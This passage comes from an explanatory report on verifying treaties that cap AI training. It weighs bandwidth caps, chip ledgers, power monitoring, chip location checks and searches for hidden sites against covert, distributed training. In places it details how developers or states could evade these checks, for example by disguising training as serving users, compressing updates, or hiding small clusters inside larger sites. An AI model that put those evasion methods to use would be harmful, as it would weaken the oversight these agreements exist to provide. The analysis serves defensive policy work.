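Video needed less bandwidth than images because each clip took so long to compute. DiLoCo cut the total data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its traffic peaks were still easy to distinguish from those of a model serving users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of 8 Mbit/s (one megabyte per second) between servers, plus an alarm if more than two gigabytes cross in an hour.

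The test used plain DiLoCo. Methods that compress the updates and spread them out would be harder to catch. By the earlier formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters needs only 6.4 Mbit/s with 4-bit numbers, H = 500 and ten-second steps. That is just under the cap, though it would set off the hourly alarm. Most proposed agreements aren't aimed at models this small, but a single cap clearly won't suit every size of model.

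Operators would also need an exception to the limit for loading a model onto the chips, because copying the example model's two terabytes of parameters at 8 Mbit/s would take 23 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the model through a server that inspectors trust, which would check that the model is approved before passing it on.

They acknowledge that this work is preliminary. The monitoring software ran on machines that the operator would control, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify its reports. It sampled traffic only every 15 seconds and didn't cover all of a real server's connections. Another prototype, by Amodo, enforces a limit with dedicated network processors, which may be harder to tamper with. The tests didn't include developers' routine experiments or work such as weather simulation, so nobody knows how often a cap would interrupt lawful work.

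Such a cap would also prevent a data center from doing lawful large-scale training. An agreement that permits some training, as MIRI's draft treaty does below 10^24 FLOP, would need to allow it at designated sites without caps, and inspectors would have to watch those sites more closely.

### Keeping chips in small groups

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design. The data center would divide its chips into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. For a model with six trillion parameters, a pod would be one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each pod could send and receive at most 1 Gbit/s, averaged over a minute. Lucid estimates that this is at least twice what the heaviest lawful use would need. Pods couldn't contact each other directly, and a router would send each user request to a randomly chosen pod.

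The design is meant to stop anyone from training a model much larger than the permitted ones. Suppose an operator tries to train one with 60 trillion parameters. At 8 bytes per parameter, its training state takes up 480 terabytes, so a single replica has to span at least 16 pods. The pods divide the layers among them, and each token's intermediate results have to cross 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back. Without a cap, each pod could process 12,000 tokens per second. If compression reduces each crossing to about 8 kilobytes, the traffic per pod is:

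```
12,000 × 30 × 8,192 bytes = 2.9 gigabytes per second
```

The cap allows 0.125 gigabytes per second, which makes training about 24 times slower. Random routing slows it by another factor of about 16, because only one pod in 16 holds the next layers. Together, the cap and random routing slow the run by a factor of about 370, and Lucid Computing gives 350 as its lower bound. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 720,000 chips for about four years.

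Lucid used an AI research tool to produce these estimates, and had not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it. The estimates also depend on the settings. A cap of 10 Gbit/s would reduce the slowdown tenfold, and the random routing helps only if inspectors control which pods each router serves. Developers would have to reorganise their services too, because a pod could only answer requests. A machine outside the pod would have to run any web search or program the model needed.

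*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "fixed set" chips, which could communicate quickly only within a group of limited size. Regulators could require data centers to separate the groups physically, or manufacturers could build the limits into the chips or their firmware. Limits in the chips would also work at undeclared sites, but they would not affect chips already sold. According to the paper, the benefits would likely be modest in the near term, and the long-term value is "increasingly questionable" because distributed training keeps getting more efficient.

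Scher and Thiergart also mention restricting the direction of traffic. Training sends gradients back from a model's later layers to its earlier ones, but serving users doesn't require this. If different chips held the earlier and later layers, network equipment could allow data to flow only forwards between them. This would probably need custom equipment, and Scher and Thiergart don't know how easily someone could fool it.

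### What the caps would do to the example run

MIRI intended its 25 Gbit/s threshold to trigger registration, not to cap bandwidth between sites, and it would work poorly as a cap. A lockstep run of the example model needs 1.6 Tbit/s, so a 25 Gbit/s cap would make it 64 times slower. Low-communication training at H = 100 needs only 4 Gbit/s, so the cap wouldn't slow it.

The two sites 9,000 miles apart in the earlier example were linked at exactly 25 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues count only faster links, so the link alone wouldn't make those sites one cluster. The clause on chips networked to work together would still cover them if inspectors could show that they were training the same model. The draft's memory limit is easier to apply. It covers any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a site holding a full replica of the example model in its chips' memory has at least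 14,000 gigabytes.

The table shows how three possible caps would affect the example run.

| Cap | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | Between sites | Lockstep training 64 times slower, low-communication training unaffected |
| 1 Gbit/s | Between racks of 72 GB200 chips | Low-communication training about 4 times slower at H = 100 |
| 8 Mbit/s | Between servers of eight H100s | Training more than 3,000 times slower |

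The cap between H100 servers is so effective because a replica of the example model needs at least 22 servers. If each holds a few of the layers, a server in the middle has to send about 27 Gbit/s of intermediate results. Even if Pluralis's hundredfold compression worked for the example model, training under the cap would still be more than 30 times slower.

Lucid's cap has much less effect on this model. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, about twice the example's training state, so each rack can hold a complete replica. By Lucid's figures for chip speed, about 24 such racks could finish the example run in 100 days without a cap. With H = 100 and 4-bit numbers, the cap would stretch that to about 400 days, though a developer willing to risk a worse model could shorten the run by synchronising less often. Lucid acknowledges that models small enough for one pod are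 outside its main analysis, but expects the cap and the router to prevent efficient training across pods anyway. The router might well add to the delay, but the cap alone doesn't support that expectation for a trillion-parameter model.

The caps have to be inside the data center because a cap at the outer boundary that leaves room for busy lawful services may also leave room for low-communication training. Lucid's allowance works out at 14 Mbit/s per chip, or roughly 6 Mbit/s for the slower H100. A site with 875 H100s would then be allowed about 5 Gbit/s in total, more than the 4 Gbit/s it needs to take part in the example run.

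Bandwidth caps between servers do less to prevent relocation, because every server can send part of the checkpoint. A single-site run on 7,000 H100s uses 875 servers. At 8 Mbit/s each, they could send the whole 14-terabyte checkpoint in about four and a half hours. A much lower cap at the site boundary would slow the transfer, but it wouldn't stop someone from carrying the checkpoint out on a drive.

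### The objection from reinforcement learning

Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that their method may not work for reinforcement learning, where most chips can generate answers while a few do the training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the limits of such checks, develops this into a serious objection. Suppose a developer has declared 95% of its chips and hidden the rest. The declared chips could generate answers, which looks like serving users, while the hidden chips trained the model on the best ones. Since most answers are of little use for training, the hidden 5% might be enough.

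The declared chips would still need regular updates to the model. Fireworks AI gives a figure of 22 gigabytes per update for a model with a trillion parameters. An update of that size would take three minutes at Lucid's cap of 1 Gbit/s, about six hours at 8 Mbit/s, and two and a half days at 0.8 Mbit/s per rack, which the essay considers close to the minimum for serving text. The tightest cap would be a real obstacle, but reinforcement learning can tolerate some delay, and the essay expresses doubt that caps alone would slow it much.

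The essay proposes three additional checks, and suggests that any one of them would probably be enough against current training methods:

- **Accounting for the work.** Inspectors re-run a sample of the declared answers and estimate how much computation or memory all the declared work required. If it accounts for more than 95% of what the chips can do, little is left for anything else.
- **Clearing the memory every few minutes.** The chips fill their memory with data that inspectors can verify, then reload the approved model. An undeclared model would be gone before a new copy could arrive over the capped link.
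- **Checking the answers more exactly.** Inspectors re-run samples so precisely that less than 0.01% of the output could come from anything except the declared model. The essay puts the figure for existing prototypes at about 1%.

When the author wrote the essay, none of these existed in a form that met its targets. Clearing the memory looks especially demanding, since it has to cover more than 99.99% of what a rack holds. The author later became more hopeful about the other two and now thinks developers of such checks could have them ready at short notice. The author guesses that finding training methods that get around them would take at least a year, or less if AI systems did much of the research.

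The objection also depends on the hidden 5%. If inspectors could account for nearly all of a country's chips, the developer would have nowhere to do the training, and even a fairly loose cap on the declared sites would be more useful.

### Monitoring the public internet

Inspectors have no equipment on an undeclared site's cables, so any monitoring would have to take place on the wider internet. Rahman ranks general bandwidth caps and internet traffic monitoring as the least viable countermeasures to distributed training.

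In Rahman's simulations, very slow connections make training much more expensive. The hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run on small clusters costs about $31 million if each cluster has a 100 Mbit/s connection, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. But the average American household gets 310 Mbit/s for downloads and 57 Mbit/s for uploads, so a government would have to slow down everyone's internet to stop a few clusters. Each cluster also contains hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips, so its owner can easily afford a better connection. If the developer is a state, it can exempt itself from any limits it sets on connection speeds.

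Most internet traffic is encrypted, so someone monitoring the links between sites can see how much data moves, when, and between which addresses, but not what the data is. Rahman finds that a cluster could contribute to a training run above 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic, an amount that many ordinary activities also produce. Traffic can also be disguised, so its volume and timing are weak evidence of whether a site is taking part in a training run.

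Cloud companies may be better placed than outside observers to detect a run divided among several providers. Kryś and colleagues think the companies might recognize one from how much data each part exchanges and with which addresses. That would again require the providers to share information, and under an international agreement some of them would be in the country under suspicion.

Unusual traffic could still help an intelligence agency decide where to request a challenge inspection, especially if the agency had other reasons to suspect the site. Rahman calls for more research on detection methods but thinks evaders have the advantage, and expects tracking the chips themselves to work better.

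## Accounting for chips across all sites

Moving a training run or splitting it across sites doesn't reduce the computation it needs. The example run takes about 700,000 H100-days of work whether one site does everything, eight sites share it or the run moves every week. In chip accounting, inspectors add up the working time of every chip the agreement covers and subtract the work they have checked. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, they can rule one out on those chips without knowing where it might have taken place.

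Other inputs would be harder to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. The paper divides the task into four claims that inspectors need to confirm:

- The declared work happened as described.
- That work was allowed.
- The declared sites did nothing else on a large scale.
- There are no undeclared sites large enough to matter, alone or together.

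A developer who wants to cheat will pick whichever claim the inspectors are worst at checking.

### A ledger for four sites

Suppose a country has declared four sites with a total of 40,000 H100s, and inspectors want to account for the chips' use over 100 days. They multiply the number of chips at each site by 100 to get the available chip-days. They then subtract the chip-days used by jobs they have confirmed, and those when they know chips were switched off or under repair.

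| Site | Chips | Chip-days available | Checked work | Checked idle time | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,640,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| C | 8,000 | 800,000 | 540,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| D | 2,000 | 200,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,990,000 | 310,000 | 700,000 |

At the speed assumed for the example run, an H100 performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so no single site could have hidden more than about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a third of the example run, and inspectors who judged each site separately might clear all four. But the four remainders add up to 700,000 chip-days, just enough for the whole run. The total would be the same whether the run had moved from A to B to C to D or trained at all four at once.

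The remainder is an upper limit on hidden work and doesn't prove that any took place. Operators may have kept poor records of lawful jobs, in which case they can reduce the remainder by supplying more evidence.

Inspectors also have to carry unexplained chip-days forward from one period to the next, because a developer can save a checkpoint and continue the run later. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, 40,000 unexplained chip-days would allow only 3.4 × 10^24. If the same amount goes unexplained every 100 days for two years, the total reaches 2.5 × 10^25, which is over the limit. An agreement also needs one total for all its members, since a run could be spread across several countries.

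### How measurement error limits the ledger

Inspectors can't detect a run that is smaller than their margin of error:

```
smallest detectable run = error × chips × days × 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP
```

Here the error is a fraction of all the chip time available. For the four sites over 100 days, it has these effects:

| Error | Chip-days that could be hidden | Largest hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
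| 1% | 40,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.3% | 12,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

The more chips a country has, the larger the training run that the same percentage error in the ledger could hide. In a country with 4 million H100s, an error of 1% would leave room for 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly six times the example run. A ledger is therefore much better suited to a high compute threshold than to the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, unless most of the chips are switched off and sealed, which makes them easy to account for.

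Honest mistakes at different sites partly cancel out. If each of the four sites has an independent error of 5%, the typical error in the total is about 119,000 chip-days. A developer who deliberately used the whole margin at every site would gain 200,000 chip-days, so inspectors should plan for the larger figure. They also need to allow for hidden work at undeclared sites, which could contribute to the same run. Baker and colleagues suggest setting separate alarms for declared and undeclared sites, each at half the overall limit.

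Much of the error comes from estimating how long a declared job should have taken. One of Baker and colleagues' methods uses this formula:

```
chip-hours explained = operations in the declared job
                       ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)
```

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work, and it can range from below 1% to around 90%. If an operator declares a job of 10^25 FLOP and inspectors assume 50% utilisation, they credit the job with 117,000 chip-days. If the engineers reached 60%, the job took only 97,000 chip-days, and the remaining 20,000 are enough for another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the engineers reached only 40%, the job took 146,000 chip-days, and an honest operator has to explain the extra 29,000.

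Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume high chip utilisation, so that cheats gain little, and help honest operators reach it. This would mean giving a rival technical assistance, though they note that the possible efficiency gains are limited.

### What a power meter adds

A meter on the power supply doesn't depend on the operator's software, but it measures energy, and the energy a chip needs per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation even a perfect meter could miss and applied the result to measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. They express this hidden computation as a fraction of the most the machine could have done in the number format the operator declared.

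In the worst case the fraction is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once, which may not be achievable. But a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 0.41. Under the strictest conditions considered, in which inspectors can also re-run the declared work at the chips' observed settings, the fraction fell to 0.059.

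If H100s behaved like A100s and the operators had declared 16-bit work, 5.9% of the four sites' capacity would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the example run, and 41% would be more than twice that run. Power readings can narrow the gaps in a ledger, but inspectors would still need to check the work itself.

A meter may be better at showing what kind of work a site is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the power swings that come with each training step. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs at sites that claimed to be serving users, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight ways of hiding training, and the most effective one evaded detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, however, they still caught at least 87% of these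 runs, and in small-scale tests this kind of hiding increased the computation needed for training by 93 to 267%.

All the power data in that study came from a simulation. It searched for cycles lasting about half a second to three seconds, so inspectors would have to widen the search to find the example run's ten-second steps. Low-communication training should still produce the pattern if the chips within each site exchange gradients at every step, but the study did not test that.

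### Counting and locating the chips

Some parts of a full account could start as soon as governments agreed to them. Others depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet.

| What inspectors need to know | Possible now | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at each site | Counting them on site, checking serial numbers, installing cameras | Chips that can prove roughly where they are |
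| What the chips did | Operators' records, power meters, interviews | Secure logs in or beside the chips, and a computing facility both sides trust |
| Whether there are other sites | Satellite images, electricity data, purchase records, whistleblowers | Chips that stop working without a current licence |

The simplest registry is a list of chips that inspectors compare with what they find. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting declared data centers, counting the chips, and leaving cameras to show that none are removed. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because many small sites can now work as one and partly because very few companies can make the chips.

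The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work even if the agreement covered very small clusters, because it doesn't rely on recognising a building from outside.

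Checking chips' locations by signal delay could replace some visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 km away, and the limit is closer to 500 km if the signal went through fibre, where light is slower. An operator can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip appear further away than it is. Checks from several servers narrow down the area.

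This check would usually show which country or region a chip is in, but not which building. That may be enough for a ledger, because chip time counts the same at either of two neighbouring sites. The check also shows that the chip is still on the register. Rahman notes that if many chips stopped responding at once, the authorities would know something was wrong.

The method relies on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this. Rahman writes that current chips lack the necessary features, and that manufacturers can't add them later unless the chips already have the right firmware. Scher and Thiergart also consider a secondary processor that owners would install beside existing chips.

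The hardware could eventually also provide records of what the chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure equipment that issues a receipt for each job without revealing its contents. A developer could then show that the receipts account for a data center's full capacity and that no job contributed to a forbidden run. Until such equipment exists, inspectors have to re-run samples of the declared work.

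### Searching for undeclared sites

Even a perfect ledger of declared sites would miss chips that were never declared. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten quote, public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. If each of those were as fast as an H100 and they could all work together efficiently, they would finish the example run in 17 hours. More realistically, the run would use 7,000 chips, or 0.035% of the world total, for 100 days.

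Satellites can find large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

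Such a site would probably be somewhere ordinary. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that underwater sites are possible but hard to maintain, and that buildings that look like normal industrial premises present fewer obstacles. Scher and colleagues suggest that authorities might have to inspect every aluminium smelter, since smelters use about as much power as the largest data centers.

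Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, about the same as 20 American homes. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most of these buildings use far less at night, but a training site runs around the clock. In a sample of buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load that steady, so a small training site with its own meter would stand out.

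Utilities have already done something similar. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, at around 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster is harder to spot when it shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip cluster and so could conceal one. Parshall also calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years.

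| Size of the run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. If developers could also place small clusters inside much larger businesses than the search assumes, the figures would rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. Smaller runs are much harder to find. By the same arithmetic, finding one of 10^24 FLOP on two clusters would take about 91,000 inspections a year.

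These numbers hold only if inspectors always recognise the chips they see, nobody has falsified the grid data and the site doesn't generate its own power. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for only 20 challenge inspections a year, so national authorities would have to make most of the visits, and other countries would have to trust the results.

### Purchases and people

Purchase records are most useful for detecting expensive projects. Rahman expects authorities to notice a private buyer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on AI chips, and suggests auditing organisations suspected of splitting up large orders, much as banks look for money laundering. But buyers can disguise their purchases, and an order of a few dozen chips may not attract attention even if they don't.

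Staff also have to install and repair the hardware. Rahman argues that a run spread over many sites needs more staff than one at a single secure site, and that any of these employees might report the run. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. By May 2026, the US Senate had passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips.

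Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees should regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, so that an employer can't tell who has reported something. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centers.

The maintenance team for a secret run could still be small. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip cluster needs about one repair visit a year, so one or two full-time technicians could look after the 131 clusters in the table. MIRI is more hopeful, arguing that an illegal network would need tens of thousands of clusters and that its owner could never be sure every technician would keep quiet. That argument is weak for runs near 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, though it may hold for the very largest ones.

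### What a secret run might cost

Rahman used a computer model to estimate the cost of training on clusters too small to need registering under MIRI's original definition. Rahman assumed that each cluster has an ordinary 100 Mbit/s internet connection and that the run lasts at most 740 days, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and software. At today's rate of progress, that limit would be four and a half months. A strict treaty would slow progress and so make long secret runs more worthwhile.

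| Size of the run | Hardware cost | Share of the computation that is effective | Equivalent well-planned run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first column counts only effective computation. To get the third column, Rahman multiplies up to four factors, each of which would be 1 if spreading the run had no cost:

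- **Synchronising rarely.** This factor is 1 − α log10(H), where α is smaller for larger models. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so synchronising every 50 steps loses about 9%.
- **Compressing the updates.** Rahman sets this at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, relying on Covenant-72B's results.
- **Averaging many replicas.** This covers the loss from combining replicas that have drifted apart. The factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and matters most in nearly all the runs.
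- **Splitting the model's layers among clusters.** The results passed between clusters have to be compressed, which loses some accuracy. This factor applies only to runs that split the model, and could be as low as 0.56 with eight stages.

The last column includes a further penalty because a small cluster can hold only a small model, which the developer has to train on far more text than is efficient. The 10^26 FLOP run therefore produces a model no better than one a single site could train with about a fifth of the computation.

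This inefficiency makes chip accounting somewhat easier. At 37% efficiency, 10^25 FLOP of effective training takes about 2.7 × 10^25 actual operations, so the developer has to hide 2.7 times as much chip time. Under a treaty that counts actual operations, the run would also become illegal long before the developer got the full benefit.

The model extrapolates far beyond the available evidence. Rahman fitted its main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more replicas. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman considers it well established that such runs could pass the proposed thresholds, but says the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

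Some assumptions favour the developer, who is assumed to have unlimited fresh text, years to train and clusters that always finish on time. Others may make training look harder than it is. Parshall modified the same model, assumed links of 1 Gbit/s and found that about 300 clusters could reach 10^26 FLOP, whereas Rahman's estimate is several thousand. The $3.8 billion figure could therefore be much too high. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP is more reliable because it involves only two clusters and little extrapolation.

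### The memory limit and other countermeasures

Rahman's results led MIRI to amend its definition of a chip cluster that must be registered. The original limit was on computing power, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster could stay under the limit and still train a large model. The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At 14 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. Training the trillion-parameter example would take at least 11 clusters of that size for each replica.

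According to Rahman, the change reduces the largest model that an unregistered cluster can hold from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and forces a developer to use about five times as many clusters for a model of the same quality. The paper estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more, rising from $31 million to about $46 million. MIRI's blog post, published a month earlier, reports that the limit "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training frontier-scale models. The two estimates may refer to runs of different sizes, but neither source explains the difference.

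The limit does not change the other two prices, because Rahman's cheapest options for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already stay within 1,280 gigabytes per cluster. Where it does raise the price, an extra $15 million won't stop a government. But more clusters give inspectors, utilities and whistleblowers more chances to notice something. The rule also places little burden on others, since a typical server with eight AI chips has only 640 gigabytes.

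Rahman also rates the available countermeasures. These are judgements rather than results from the model.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
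| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

None of the measures rates higher than medium against a state. The registry has the best overall rating, but it depends on location checks that current chips can't perform.

### Chips the ledger may miss

Chips already sold are the largest gap in this accounting. Even if every new chip could report its location, existing chips would remain useful for years, and a developer could combine old and new chips in one run. Scher and colleagues' 120-day deadline for moving chips into declared facilities would help, because any chip found elsewhere after that would be a violation. But inspectors would first need a reasonable estimate of how many chips exist.

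Smuggling matters more as the threshold falls. Diverting thousands of chips leaves a noticeable gap in delivery records, but the 10^24 FLOP run in Rahman's model needs only a few dozen. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible for now. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards, although Pluralis's long-distance run used mostly those cards.

A state can undermine several parts of the account at once, because it may control the electricity company, the customs service and the police who would receive a whistleblower's report. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Foreign inspectors could compare a country's register with chip factories' delivery records and ask about any chip that appears only in the delivery records. For chips the country makes itself, they would also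 need access to its factories.
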